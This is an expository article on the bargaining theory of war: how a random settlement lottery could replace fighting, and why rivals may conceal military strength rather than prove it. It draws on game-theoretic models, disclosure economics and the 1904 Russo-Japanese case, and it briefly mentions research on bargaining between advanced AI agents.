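# Revealing military strength to agree settlement odds, or keeping capabilities secret

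## How a lottery could replace a fight, and why rivals disagree about the odds

A settlement lottery is a binding random draw that gives the whole of a disputed prize to one of two rivals, in place of a fight. The idea belongs to the bargaining theory of war, the branch of political science that treats fighting as a destructive way of deciding who gets what. Two countries that both claim a holy site, or two dynasties that both claim a throne, cannot easily split what they want, but they could draw lots for it. If each side's chance in the draw equalled its chance of winning the war, each would be as likely to get the prize as if they had fought, without the deaths and expense of war.

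The hard part is setting the odds, because each side knows things about its own forces that the other does not, and so the two may disagree about who would win. Showing evidence of strength could settle the disagreement, but the rival may also learn from it how to counter, copy or attack the capabilities revealed. Governments face this dilemma with secret weapons and war plans, and some writers on AI expect advanced AI systems to face it with one another.

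### The acceptable range

An essay from IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies conflict, calls the bargaining view the modern paradigm in explanations of war. Scholars who hold this view ask why states fail to negotiate a settlement when fighting destroys resources that a deal would save. The political scientist James Fearon gave the puzzle its present form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). After any costly war, both sides would have been better off with the same final result and no fighting.

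In Fearon's model, sides A and B want a prize worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. If they fight, A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Fighting has a cost of cA for A and cB for B, whether they win or lose. These costs are relative to the prize's value, so a side with little to gain has high costs even if it expects little damage. On average, then, fighting is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B.

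Now let the two consider a settlement lottery that A wins with probability x and B with probability 1 − x. These chances are the settlement odds. A prefers the lottery to fighting when x is greater than p − cA. B prefers it when 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as x being less than p + cB. Both prefer it when

p − cA < x < p + cB.

This interval is the acceptable range. It always contains p, and its width is the sum of the two costs. If A would win seven fights in ten, and fighting would cost A 0.1 and B 0.15, any settlement odds for A between 0.6 and 0.85 suit both sides better than a fight.

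Fearon mostly considers prizes that the sides can divide, and lists indivisibility as a possible but unconvincing reason for war. Rivals can usually pay each other or link one issue to another, and failing that they can take turns or randomize. Fearon notes that Mafia families have apparently avoided internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is not a separate explanation of war. If A would win a fight with probability p, and fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize's value, then A gets p(1 − d) on average and B gets (1 − p)(1 − d). A costless lottery with the same odds gives them p and 1 − p, which is more for both. However the sides fight or bargain, both do better with such a lottery than with any costly process that ends with one of them holding the prize. Powell compares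 the lottery to binding arbitration, which both parties to a contract dispute prefer to a trial if their chances are about the same in either. The lottery's result must also be binding, and Powell thinks the main obstacle is that the loser may be able to go back on it.

In most of the literature, rivals divide the prize rather than hold a lottery for it. A risk-neutral side, which cares only about averages, values 70% of the prize the same as a 70% chance of all of it. The range of shares that two such sides would accept is therefore also the range of settlement odds, and results about one apply to the other. This equivalence fails for a side that dislikes risk, because it prefers the certain share. Fearon points out that risk aversion widens the range of shares that both sides prefer to fighting. It does not widen the range of lotteries in the same way, because a lottery for the whole prize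 is the same kind of gamble as the fight. For the same reason, a side that enjoys risk has no cause to reject the lottery, since Powell's comparison between a costly gamble and a costless one at equal odds applies to it too.

### What happens when the estimates differ

All of this assumes that both sides know p. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, states this assumption explicitly in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. In the paper's example, two parties replace a war over territory with a lottery that has the same odds as the war, provided that those odds are common knowledge.

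Suppose instead that A believes it would win with probability a, and B believes it would win with probability b. A will not accept settlement odds below a − cA. B will not accept less than b − cB for itself, so it will not let A have more than 1 − b + cB. Some lottery suits both only if A's minimum is no higher than B's maximum, which comes to

a + b ≤ 1 + cA + cB.

When the rivals agree on the odds, a and b add up to 1 and the condition holds easily. When both are optimistic, the sum rises above 1, and whether they can still settle depends on how much they would lose by fighting. If war would be ruinous, they can disagree widely about who would win and still have a lottery both would accept, but a small disagreement is enough to rule out every lottery when they would lose little.

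In Fearon's example, the prize is $100 and war costs each side $20. If both know that the chances are even, fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off. If each side is instead sure of victory, each values the fight at $80 and will not accept less, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both. In a settlement lottery, each would insist on at least an 80% chance. In the formula, a and b add up to 2, while the costs allow a sum of at most 1.4. If each side had put its own chances at 70%, an even draw would just have been acceptable to both.

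Satisfying the condition does not guarantee peace, because a side may prefer to gamble on getting a better deal. Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, set out the standard model of that gamble, with a divisible prize and two risk-neutral sides, so it carries over to a lottery. One side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing whether the other is strong or weak. (In the language of these models, strong and weak are two possible types of player, a type being the full set of private facts about it.)

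Suppose a strong A would win a fight with probability 0.8 and a weak A with probability 0.4, fighting costs each side 0.1, and B thinks there is a 60% chance that A is strong. If B offers A settlement odds of 0.7, either type accepts and B keeps a 0.3 chance of the prize. If B offers 0.3, only a weak A accepts. The low offer has a 40% chance of giving B a 0.7 chance of the prize and a 60% chance of leading to a fight worth 0.1 to B, for an average of 0.34. B therefore makes the low offer, and if A is strong they fight, even though settlement odds for A between 0.70 and 0.74 would have suited both. That range exists because B's average estimate of its own win probability, 0.36, and a strong A's, 0.8, add up to 1.16, which is under the limit of 1.2. In the model, B risks a fight whenever it thinks a strong opponent is unlikely enough, which with these numbers means a probability below two-thirds.

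Fearon shows that two sides who agree on their odds of winning can still fight if one of them does not know how much the other minds the costs of war.

### Why honest sharing should close the gap

In the best-known statement of the problem, the historian Geoffrey Blainey wrote that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. He attributed the disagreement largely to moods and national fervour. Fearon separates three possible sources. Leaders may let emotion bias their estimates. Analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions because war is complicated and their reasoning is limited. Finally, each side may have private information, meaning things it knows about its own strength, plans or costs that the other does not.

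Fully rational sides could disagree about the odds only because of private information. Fearon relies on the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that two rational people with identical information about an uncertain event should give it the same probability. Robert Aumann later concluded from this that rational people cannot "agree to disagree", meaning it cannot be common knowledge between them that they are rational and that their estimates differ. Real general staffs surely fall short of this demanding standard, but it is useful for working out how much disagreement would remain if everyone reasoned well.

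By this standard, a leader who is confident because of a secret should remember that the enemy has secrets too. An enemy's readiness to fight is therefore a warning, and this has led some theorists to doubt that shared optimism can cause a war between rational states. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, proved that rational sides never fight out of mutual optimism in one class of models, where war happens only if both sides prefer it to a negotiated settlement. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, contrasts this doubt with the events of 1914, when Russia's French allies and its German enemies both celebrated its general mobilization.

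Slantchev and Tarar reply that the proof depends on assuming that either side can impose peace on terms its opponent finds worse than war, and that those terms are fixed regardless of what happens in the crisis. Their reply seems right for a settlement lottery, since neither side can force the other into a draw at odds it finds worse than fighting. In their own model, optimism leads to war because it encourages stingy offers and because a strong side takes risks to show its strength.

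An honest exchange of information would remove the danger. If both sides shared everything they knew, rational leaders would reach the same estimate of p, a and b would again sum to 1, and the acceptable range would reappear. Fearon notes that economists who study lawsuits took the same path, first blaming costly trials on different expectations about the verdict and later tracing those expectations to what each party privately knew about its case. An explanation for war must therefore include both the lack of information and, in Fearon's words, "whatever it is that prevents its disclosure".

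Rivals disagree about the odds partly because each side wants good terms. A weak side would claim to be strong to get a better settlement, so a claim without proof persuades nobody. A side that really is strong may still have reason to keep its capabilities secret, even though this leaves its rival overconfident, because revealing them could make it more vulnerable or spoil a first strike.

Sharing information would not prevent every war. Powell's counterexample is Britain before the Second World War. In 1938 British leaders were deeply uncertain about Hitler's aims, but as they learned more, they grew surer that he wanted more than they were willing to give. The motive for concealment matters where better knowledge would have led to a deal, and the war Fearon uses as his main example looks like such a case.

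### Japan and Russia in 1904

In 1903 Japan and Russia exchanged proposals over Korea and Manchuria. Japan offered compromises more than once, but the Tsar and his advisers made no real concessions. They did not want a war in Asia, which they saw as a costly diversion from more important theatres, but they believed Japan would not dare attack and would have to settle for less. Russian leaders thought their forces could almost certainly defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed.

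At the imperial council that decided for war on 4 February 1904, the Japanese chief of staff put the chances of victory at fifty-fifty if the attack began immediately. Opinions within the leadership varied, but few senior figures seem to have been highly confident, and the navy asked for two more weeks to even the odds at sea. The two countries' estimates of their own chances added up to more than 1. If "almost certainly" means 95%, the sum was 1.45, and no settlement could have suited both unless their combined expected costs of war were at least 45% of the value of what was at stake.

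Much of the gap came from things that Japan knew and Russia did not. Japan's intelligence service was by far the better of the two, and it had given the army a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in Northeast Asia and helped it plan an effective offensive. Japanese leaders also knew how much a decade of reform, training and investment had improved their army, which had been little tested in war. Britain, recently allied with Japan, was the only European power with a fair idea of this improvement.

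According to Fearon, almost all historians who have examined the case closely think the Japanese government would have compromised if Russia had done so too. Japan therefore had a motive to correct the Russian estimate, but no good way to do it. The Russians would have had no reason to believe an announcement that Japan's army was excellent. A full explanation of how Japan meant to win might have convinced them, but they would also have learned from it what to prepare for. Some of what Japan knew concerned Russia's weak points, which Russia could have begun to repair as soon as it heard of them. The even chance of winning that the chief of staff gave Japan also depended on attacking at once.

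The case is an illustration and cannot support a theory by itself. Fearon thought it plausible that the wish to hide capabilities and strategy explained some disagreements about relative power, but wrote in 1995 that "the theoretical logic has not been worked out". Models of bluffing and costly signals already existed, but they did not account for a side that would gain if its rival believed its claims of strength and lose if the rival learned how it planned to fight and with what.

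### Strength and the detail behind it

Such an account has to separate two things that Japan's secret combined. One is how strong a side is, which is all the rivals need to know to set the odds. The other is exploitable detail, which would let a rival counter, copy or attack a capability. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay on how advanced AI systems might come to fight, represents a side's private information as a pair (θ, v). Here θ measures the side's military strength and determines its probability of winning, p(θ), while v is information about secret military technology that it does not want its rival to learn.

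A settlement lottery uses only p(θ). If a side could prove θ without revealing v, it could safely correct its rival's estimate, though Clifton warns that limiting a disclosure in this way may be difficult. It was especially difficult for Japan in 1904, because the best evidence for its θ, roughly an even chance of victory, was a plan of attack that would work only if Russia did not know it.

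## Why claims of strength are doubted, and when proof would be enough

Japan had a secret plan to protect in 1904, but a side can struggle to convince its rival of its strength even when it has no such secret and could safely let the rival measure its forces. Claims without evidence still fail in that case, and costly signals work only in part. Proof ought to be enough, and according to a well-known argument in economics, the strong would volunteer it.

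### An offer that only the weak accept

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) adapts Slantchev and Tarar's take-it-or-leave-it model to two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 makes the offer without knowing whether country 2's army is weak or strong. The paper's offer is a share of the territory, but because both countries are risk-neutral, it could equally be settlement odds for country 2.

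Suppose a weak country 2 would win a war with probability 0.3 and a strong one with probability 0.7, and fighting costs each country 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.2 to a weak country 2 and 0.6 to a strong one, so country 1 has the same choice between a safe offer and a risky one as B had in the earlier example. Offering 0.6 secures peace and leaves it a 0.4 chance of the prize. Offering 0.2 leaves it 0.8 if country 2 is weak, but leads to a war worth only 0.2 to it if country 2 is strong. When country 1 believes with probability q that its opponent is strong, the low offer is worth

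0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8 − 0.6q

on average. This is more than 0.4 whenever q is below 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Below that threshold country 1 makes the low offer and fights if country 2 is strong.

When country 2 refuses, country 1 learns that its opponent is strong and would then rather offer 0.6 than fight. But it cannot plan to raise its offer after a refusal, because a weak country 2 would then refuse too, and country 1 would learn nothing. Slantchev and Tarar examine a version in which the side making offers can always reopen talks and so prevent a war. That side never concedes anything, and it learns nothing from its opponent's refusals.

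With more than two types of opponent, a single refusal may not convince the side making offers that it faces the strongest type. In one of their examples, the opponent's win probability is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, there is a one-in-three chance that it is the middle type, and fighting costs each side 0.1. If the side making offers thinks the chance of facing the strongest type is below 40%, it begins with the lowest offer. After a refusal it would still prefer the middle offer to the highest, and the strongest type would refuse the middle offer too.

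### Claims that cost nothing

Country 2 could announce that it is strong. If country 1 believed this, it would offer 0.6 instead of 0.2, so a weak country 2 would gain 0.4 by lying. Both the weak and strong types would therefore make the same claim, which gives country 1 no reason to change its offer. Game theorists call messages that don't directly affect payoffs "cheap talk".

Fearon proved a general form of this result for a model in which one state can make any announcement before the other makes its demand. In every equilibrium where the demand isn't random, the second state makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war is the same as if nobody had spoken. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) contains a similar proof for a model of cooperation between groups. In both models, messages convey no information because every type of sender wants the same response. Messages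 can be informative when types want different responses, for example when only some parties to a trade are serious about negotiating. They can also be informative when rivals meet often enough for a reputation for honesty to be worth keeping.

Fearon's historical example concerns willingness to fight, which is as hard to convey as strength. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect in Berlin because German leaders knew that Russia would have said the same if it had been bluffing. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

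### Signals that cost something

A state can try to be more convincing by taking actions that burden it or its leaders. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public commitments that leaders would suffer politically for breaking. Such a signal is informative only if a weaker or less determined state would not want to send it.

Spending alone cannot meet this condition in the model of the two countries. Suppose country 2 could get settlement odds of 0.7 by convincing country 1 that it was strong. A strong country 2 can get 0.6 by fighting, so being believed is worth at most 0.1 to it. A weak country 2 could never get odds above 0.4 if country 1 knew it was weak, so being taken for strong is worth at least 0.3 to it. A weak country 2 would therefore match anything a strong one was willing to spend. Spending is better suited to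 showing how much a side wants the prize, because a side that values it more will spend more to get it.

To be believed, a signal of strength has to hurt the weak more than the strong. The risk of war does this, since fighting is worth 0.2 to the weak type and 0.6 to the strong type, so refusing the low offer is informative when an announcement is not. According to Slantchev and Tarar, a core insight of signaling research is that an informative signal must generally create a real risk of war. Fearon adds that signaling may make war more likely, and that a rising state may seek out a war to show that it is stronger than others realize.

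Leaders can also stake their standing at home on a threat. Political scientists call the damage they suffer if they then back down an audience cost. If leaders cannot make this cost high enough, bluffing remains possible. A state can instead "burn money", which means accepting a loss it cannot recover whatever happens. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) finds that burning money works better than such limited audience costs if, and only if, bluffing and backing down would otherwise be common enough.

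Mobilizing troops combines the two mechanisms. The state pays for mobilization whatever happens, and the improved chance of winning makes fighting more attractive relative to backing down. Fearon had modelled each mechanism separately and found no bluffing in equilibrium with either. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, modelled them together and found that bluffing still occurs in equilibrium.

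In Slantchev's model, a defender holds a territory that a challenger may want. The challenger's value for the territory is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the challenger knows it. The defender mobilizes first, and the challenger then either drops the matter or mobilizes too. If the challenger mobilizes, the defender can concede the whole territory or resist. If the defender resists, the challenger must attack or back down.

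Slantchev gives an example in which fighting would cost the challenger a lot (0.35). The defender values the territory at 0.6 but mobilizes only 0.07. Every challenger that values the territory at more than 0.33 then mobilizes just enough to make the defender concede. Those with values between 0.33 and 0.42 are bluffing, since they would back down if the defender resisted. They make up 9% of all possible challengers and 13% of those that mobilize. The defender still concedes, because the other 87% would fight and the challenger's mobilization has worsened the defender's prospects in a war. The defender could have deterred the bluffers by mobilizing about 0.28 at the start, but that would have cost more than it was worth.

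When fighting reduces the challenger's payoff by only 0.01, the defender mobilizes 0.25 and bluffing is no longer worthwhile. Challengers with values below 0.36 stay out, and those above 0.55 mobilize enough to make the defender concede. Those in between mobilize less, so the defender resists and they fight. The risk of war is 19% at the outset and 30% once the challenger has mobilized. Uncertainty causes at least some of this risk, because if the defender knew the challenger's value was 0.5, it would mobilize about 0.37 and the challenger would give up.

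In this model, bluffing occurs only where there is no danger of war. Slantchev suspects that bluffs always succeed because only one side has private information, and that a challenger uncertain about the defender might sometimes bluff and meet resistance. The private information is how much that side wants the territory, while the armies are visible to both sides. Mobilization makes the armies stronger without revealing how good they already were, which is what Japan would have needed to show.

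### Proof, and the pressure to give it

Verifiable disclosure avoids these difficulties because a weak side cannot imitate it. Suppose country 2 can invite inspectors who will measure its army accurately, at no cost and without learning anything else. A strong country 2 invites them, country 1 offers 0.6, and the two settle. If country 2 does not invite them, country 1 concludes that it is weak and offers 0.2, which a weak country 2 accepts. Neither case leads to war, and country 1 learns country 2's true strength even without an inspection. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that country 1's inference requires common knowledge that country 2 could have proved its strength.

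Economists call this process unraveling because, with many types, it works from the top down. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) illustrates it with firms. The firm with the best news discloses it, so silence now implies that a firm's news is not the best. The firm with the next best news therefore discloses too, and so on.

The same thing would happen with armies. Suppose an army's chance of winning is 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, all equally likely, and each side's settlement odds equal its rival's estimate of its chance of winning. If every army kept silent, the estimate would be 0.6, so armies with a chance of 0.7 or 0.9 would do better to prove their strength. The estimate for a silent army would then fall to 0.4, so an army with a chance of 0.5 would prove its strength as well. Only the weakest would have no reason to do so, and its silence would identify it. Grossman and Milgrom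 each published the general result in 1981. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarizes it, the side holding the evidence reveals all of it if that side can prove any true claim.

In the take-it-or-leave-it model, however, a strong country 2 gains nothing by proving its strength. If it keeps silent, it gets the low offer, refuses it and fights, which is worth 0.6. If it proves its strength, country 1 offers exactly 0.6. Peace saves 0.2 in war costs, all of which goes to country 1, whose expected result rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Country 2 is therefore indifferent, although DiGiovanni and Clifton write that it prefers to prove its strength. It has a reason to do so only if it gets a share of the savings. Settlement odds of 0.7, equal to its probability of winning, would split the savings evenly.

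A weak country 2 can lose a lot from unraveling. If country 1 thinks its opponent is probably strong, with q above 0.67, it offers 0.6 to everyone, including a weak country 2. Once country 1 takes silence to mean weakness, a weak country 2 gets only 0.2.

### When silence does not mean weakness

DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a theorem by Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet that full unraveling is certain if every type can prove what it is and there is no circle of types in which each wants to pass for the next. The two-country model has no such circle, because weak countries want to seem strong but strong countries don't want to seem weak. However, a strong country that hopes to surprise its enemy may well want to seem weak, which would complete a circle.

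Even without such a circle, country 1 may doubt that its opponent has any proof to give. An excellent army that has never fought may have no way to prove its strength. Dye (1985) first analysed this kind of doubt for firms, and *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) lists it among the standard reasons why unraveling fails, along with costly disclosure and evidence that can establish only some claims.

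In the two-country model, the doubt can even cause a war. Suppose country 1 thinks there is a 70% chance that country 2 is strong. If nobody can prove anything, country 1 offers 0.6 and there is peace. But suppose half of all strong countries can prove their strength, and doing so earns them slightly more than 0.6. They reveal it, and the chance that a silent country is strong falls to 0.35/0.65, or about 54%. This is below the 67% threshold, so country 1 makes the low offer to any silent country and fights the strong ones that had no proof. The risk of war rises from zero to 35% because only some strong countries can prove their strength.

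Proof may also be expensive. In the standard model of costly disclosure, a firm wants investors to value it highly and can pay a fixed cost c to prove its true value. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and firms below some threshold t keep silent, investors value a silent firm at t/2. A firm at the threshold is indifferent between disclosing and keeping silent, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. If proof costs 0.1, every firm worth more than 0.2 discloses.

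A cost of proving strength does more damage when the alternative is war. By proving its strength, a strong country 2 gains at most its share of the war costs avoided, which total 0.2 here. If proof costs more than that share, it stays silent and fights.

In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) combine two obstacles to disclosure, lack of evidence and cost, in one model. Each firm has a disclosure cost that outsiders cannot see, and a firm with no evidence has an infinite cost. They show that full disclosure is still possible if very bad outcomes are common enough, because investors then think so poorly of silent firms that even firms with bad news disclose it. Their data on managers' earnings forecasts include a good deal of bad news, which models with a single fixed cost cannot explain. They say costs differ between firms partly because competitors can copy some technologies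 more easily than others, and revealing a weapon or a war plan can carry the same kind of cost.

How much evidence a state can withhold also depends on its rival's options. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) deals with audiences that choose among a few actions, such as a buyer deciding between two or three products. The seller can get away with withholding some evidence because small differences in quality would not change the buyer's choice. A rival that can only fight or give way is similar to this buyer. But settlement odds can take any value, so a lottery should leave less room for withholding evidence.

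### Revealing strength before a contest

In all these examples, proof affects an offer or a price. If the two sides will compete regardless, proof may affect how hard the rival competes. Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2010), in *Information sharing in contests*, study this with an all-pay auction, in which the side that spends more wins the prize and neither gets its money back. Economists use it to model research races and advertising battles. In their model, each of two firms privately knows what winning would be worth to it and can commit to giving the other hard evidence of that value.

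Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both firms keep their values secret, a firm with value s spends s²/2 and expects a profit of s²/2. For a firm with a value of 0.8, both figures are 0.32. If only that firm reveals its value, a rival with a value below about 0.29 gives up. Any other rival spends 0.8 times the amount by which its own value exceeds 0.29, which is more than it would have spent under secrecy if its value is above about 0.37. A rival with a value of 0.8, for example, spends 0.41 instead of 0.32. The expected profit of the firm that revealed its value falls from 0.32 to 0.23.

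Kovenock and colleagues prove that a firm deciding on its own does worse by revealing how much it values the prize than by keeping this secret, whatever the other firm does. When values are evenly spread, the firm with the highest value loses the most by revealing it, which is the reverse of what drives unraveling. The result also holds when both firms value the prize equally but have different costs of competing, which is much closer to a difference in military strength.

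Firms are no worse off if they agree to reveal their values to each other. The firm with a value of 0.8 still expects 0.32. Average spending falls from 0.167 to 0.139 per firm, but the firm that values the prize less now sometimes wins, and the two effects cancel out. The firms would not make such an agreement if the prize were worth the same to both and each had only part of the information about its value.

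The case against revealing alone is less clear if firms decide after learning their values. Both staying silent is still an equilibrium, but so is both disclosing, because each firm would respond to the other's silence by spending aggressively. In that second equilibrium, every firm is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so it has no positive reason to disclose.

Firms in an all-pay auction cannot settle, so the example applies only partly to countries that can. If country 2 proves its strength and country 1 then agrees to a lottery, it does not matter how hard country 1 would have fought. But if the talks fail after the disclosure, country 1 can use what it learned to decide how heavily to arm, even though the inspectors found no secret it could exploit.

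## When proof of strength also exposes a weakness

The inspections described so far reveal only the strength of country 2's army. DiGiovanni and Clifton also consider inspections that reveal more. In their main example, country 2 has a weak point, and any inspection that establishes how strong its army is also shows country 1 where that weak point is. A strong country 2 may then prefer war to proving its strength.

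### A weak point in one of two places

The weak point is in one of two places, which country 1 thinks equally likely. Country 1 can make a sneak attack on either place, whether or not the countries go to war. Suppose it gains 0.1 if it guesses right and loses 0.15 if it guesses wrong, and a right guess costs country 2 0.15. (The paper gives no figures. It requires only that a wrong guess cost country 1 more than a right one would gain it.)

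The rest of the model is as before. A strong country 2 wins with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3, and each country's cost of fighting is 0.1.

If country 1 does not know where the weak point is, an attack is worth

0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.15 = −0.025

to it on average, so it does not attack. After an inspection it knows the place, the attack is worth 0.1, and it goes ahead.

Suppose country 2 is strong, but country 1 thinks it is probably weak. If country 2 stays silent, country 1 offers 0.2, and country 2 refuses and fights a war worth 0.6 to it. If country 2 admits the inspectors, country 1 offers 0.6 and country 2 accepts, but the sneak attack lowers its payoff by 0.15, to 0.45. Refusing the offer would not help, because a war and a sneak attack together would also leave it with 0.45. Country 2 therefore stays silent, and the two countries fight.

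Unraveling fails here because a strong country can lose only a limited amount by staying silent. Investors can value a silent firm as low as they like, and the firm has to accept that valuation. Country 1 can also assume the worst of a silent opponent and make its lowest offer, but a strong country 2 can refuse and still get 0.6 by fighting. Once strong countries stay silent too, country 1 can no longer treat silence as evidence of weakness.

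War is wasteful here, even after counting the damage from the sneak attack that would follow an inspection. War leaves country 1 with 0.2 and country 2 with 0.6, a total of 0.8. Inspection, settlement and sneak attack would leave them with 0.5 and 0.45, a total of 0.95. Country 1 would gain 0.3 from the inspection, but country 2 decides whether to allow it and would lose 0.15. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, a later version of the same paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) conclude that the ability to disclose is not enough for peace in this example if disclosure is unconditional, with no promise from country 1 in return.

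### How large a loss rules out disclosure

The example does not show how large the harm has to be before a strong side keeps silent. A general rule follows from the same model, though it is this reference's own calculation and does not appear in the paper. Let p be the strong side's win probability, c1 and c2 the two countries' costs of fighting, and L everything that country 2 loses by disclosing. A settlement saves c1 + c2, and s is the fraction of that saving that goes to country 2. If silence leads to war, it is worth p − c2. Disclosure brings settlement odds of p − c2 + s(c1 + c2), from which country 2 must subtract L. It therefore discloses only when

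L < s(c1 + c2).

In the take-it-or-leave-it model, s is zero, so any loss, however small, keeps country 2 silent. With total war costs of 0.2 and an even split of the saving, the limit is 0.1, so a loss of 0.15 still prevents disclosure. Country 2 would disclose despite that loss only if it received more than three-quarters of the saving, which means settlement odds above 0.75.

If L exceeds the total cost of the war, 0.2, no split of the saving makes unconditional disclosure worthwhile. Country 1 could increase its offer out of what it gains from the sneak attack, but it would have to promise this before the inspection, because afterwards it would have no reason to pay.

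When the odds in a settlement lottery match those of the fight, country 2 gains c2, its own cost of war, by settling at p instead of fighting. It therefore discloses only when L is less than c2. A country that expects to suffer little in a war then has little reason to show its strength, even if the war would ruin its rival. Suppose war would cost 0.18 for country 1 and only 0.02 for country 2. The total is still 0.2, but a lottery at matching odds would give country 2 a tenth of the saving, and it would not disclose if L were above 0.02. To split the saving evenly, the lottery would have to give country 2 a 0.78 chance of the prize, although its chance of winning the war is 0.7.

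### Attack, countermeasure and copying

The loss L can arise in different ways, which affect a settlement differently. The sneak attack is separate from the fight over the prize, so it leaves country 2's win probability at 0.7 and the acceptable range between 0.6 and 0.8. Country 2 suffers only if country 1 carries out the attack, so if something prevented the attack, country 2 could disclose without incurring L.

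Evidence of strength alone can provoke some attacks, even if the attacker learns no hidden details. *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) describes a model of this kind that Wagenhofer published in 1990. A firm wants investors to value it highly, but a competitor will take some harmful action if it believes the firm is worth more than a certain amount. Suppose firms' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the competitor acts against any firm it believes to be worth 0.7 or more, and its action costs the firm 0.5. In one equilibrium, firms worth less than 0.4 stay silent, and so do those worth between 0.7 and 0.9. Investors value all silent firms at 0.4, which is too low to provoke the competitor. A firm worth 0.8 would be left with only 0.3 if it disclosed, so it stays silent. Firms worth more than 0.9 disclose and accept the harm.

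Full disclosure is always another equilibrium in Wagenhofer's model, since investors may assume the worst of any firm that keeps silent. This pressure to disclose is much weaker on a country that can fight instead of settling. Even for firms, Suijs finds that full disclosure is never an equilibrium once making any disclosure carries a fixed cost, such as an auditor's fee, however small.

Disclosure can also let an opponent develop a countermeasure that lowers a country's chance of winning a war. Suppose the inspectors find no weak point to raid but see how country 2's strong army plans to win, and country 1 can use this to reduce country 2's win probability from 0.7 to 0.55. Both countries know about the reduction, so a settlement lottery that matches the new odds of war gives country 2 a 0.55 chance of the prize. That is less than the 0.6 it could get by keeping its secret and fighting.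 The countermeasure lowers country 2's chance of the prize by 0.15 even though the countries settle and neither attacks. The disclosure rule still holds, with L equal to the drop in the win probability.

Fearon had this kind of loss in mind when he wrote about Japan in 1904. Suppose, for illustration, that explaining the plan of attack would have lowered Japan's chances from the even odds its chief of staff estimated to 30%. With a settlement matching those lower odds, disclosure would have benefited Japan only if it expected the war to cost it more than a fifth of what was at stake.

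Higher stakes make this problem worse, because a countermeasure reduces country 2's chance of winning, and that loss matters more when the prize is worth more. By contrast, the prize's value doesn't affect how the damage from a sneak attack compares with the cost of war. If the prize doubles in value while the cost of war stays the same, the largest drop in win probability that country 2 would accept is halved. In the extreme case, if disclosure reduced country 2's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.3, the army whose strength the inspectors had verified would be no better than a weak one.

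A countermeasure lowers the settlement odds only if country 1 can prepare it, or credibly threaten to, before the two sides fix those odds. Country 1 therefore has a reason to prolong the talks once it has seen the evidence.

Proof of a capability may also help a rival copy it. Economists have studied this problem among firms, where proof that a firm has a better technology may teach a competitor how to use it. *Share to Scare* (Jansen 2023) models two firms in a market without patents where imitation costs nothing. Sharing a technology has what Jansen calls a signaling effect, because a competitor that learns it faces an efficient firm may produce less. It also has an expropriation effect, because the competitor can adopt the technology.

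A simplified example shows how the two effects compare. Two firms sell the same product at a price of 10 minus the total quantity they sell. One firm's cost is 4 per unit. The other's is 2, but its competitor thinks 2 and 4 are equally likely. If the efficient firm keeps its cost secret, it earns about 10.0. If it could prove its cost without being copied, the competitor would cut production and the efficient firm's profit would rise to 11.1. If the proof also let the competitor produce at a cost of 2, that profit would fall to 7.1.

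In Jansen's full model, where both firms have private information, at most one of them tends to share in equilibrium. If the firms have similar ranges of possible technologies, there is an equilibrium in which neither shares anything. The incentive to share is strongest for mid-quality technologies. As a technology gets better, the gain from signaling rises at a steady rate, but the risk of losing the advantage to the competitor rises at an increasing rate.

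Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little patents and big secrets*, reach a similar conclusion about the best technologies. Their innovator can reveal part of an invention and keep the rest secret, and a competitor tries to infer from the disclosure how much the innovator knows. When legal protection is weak, innovators patent small inventions and disclose them fully, but protect very large ones mainly by secrecy. Disclosure can still benefit the innovator, and Anton and Yao suggest that Ford may have released so much technical knowledge about its moving assembly line partly to show competitors how cheaply it could produce cars.

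Two hostile states have no patent court to turn to, so the relevant cases are those with weak or no protection. These cases suggest that the side with the greatest lead often has the most to lose from being copied. Unraveling has to start with the strongest type, so it may never begin if that type has the largest L.

After a settlement lottery, the rival still has what it copied and can use it in a later dispute or pass it to an ally. The discloser should include all these future losses in L, while the saving compared with L comes from avoiding a single war. A government might therefore reveal a capability to prevent a major war but keep it secret in a minor dispute.

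### What depends on the model's assumptions

The weak-point example assumes that country 2 must show everything or nothing. If it could prove its strength without revealing the weak point's location, L would be zero and unraveling would resume, provided country 1 knew that such proof was possible. Some methods aim to prove strength without exposing weaknesses, but whether a side can do this depends on the evidence. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect that advanced AI agents could find this hard. An agent that proved something about itself by sharing its source code, or all the parameters of a neural network that has no clearly separate parts, might also expose details that others could exploit.

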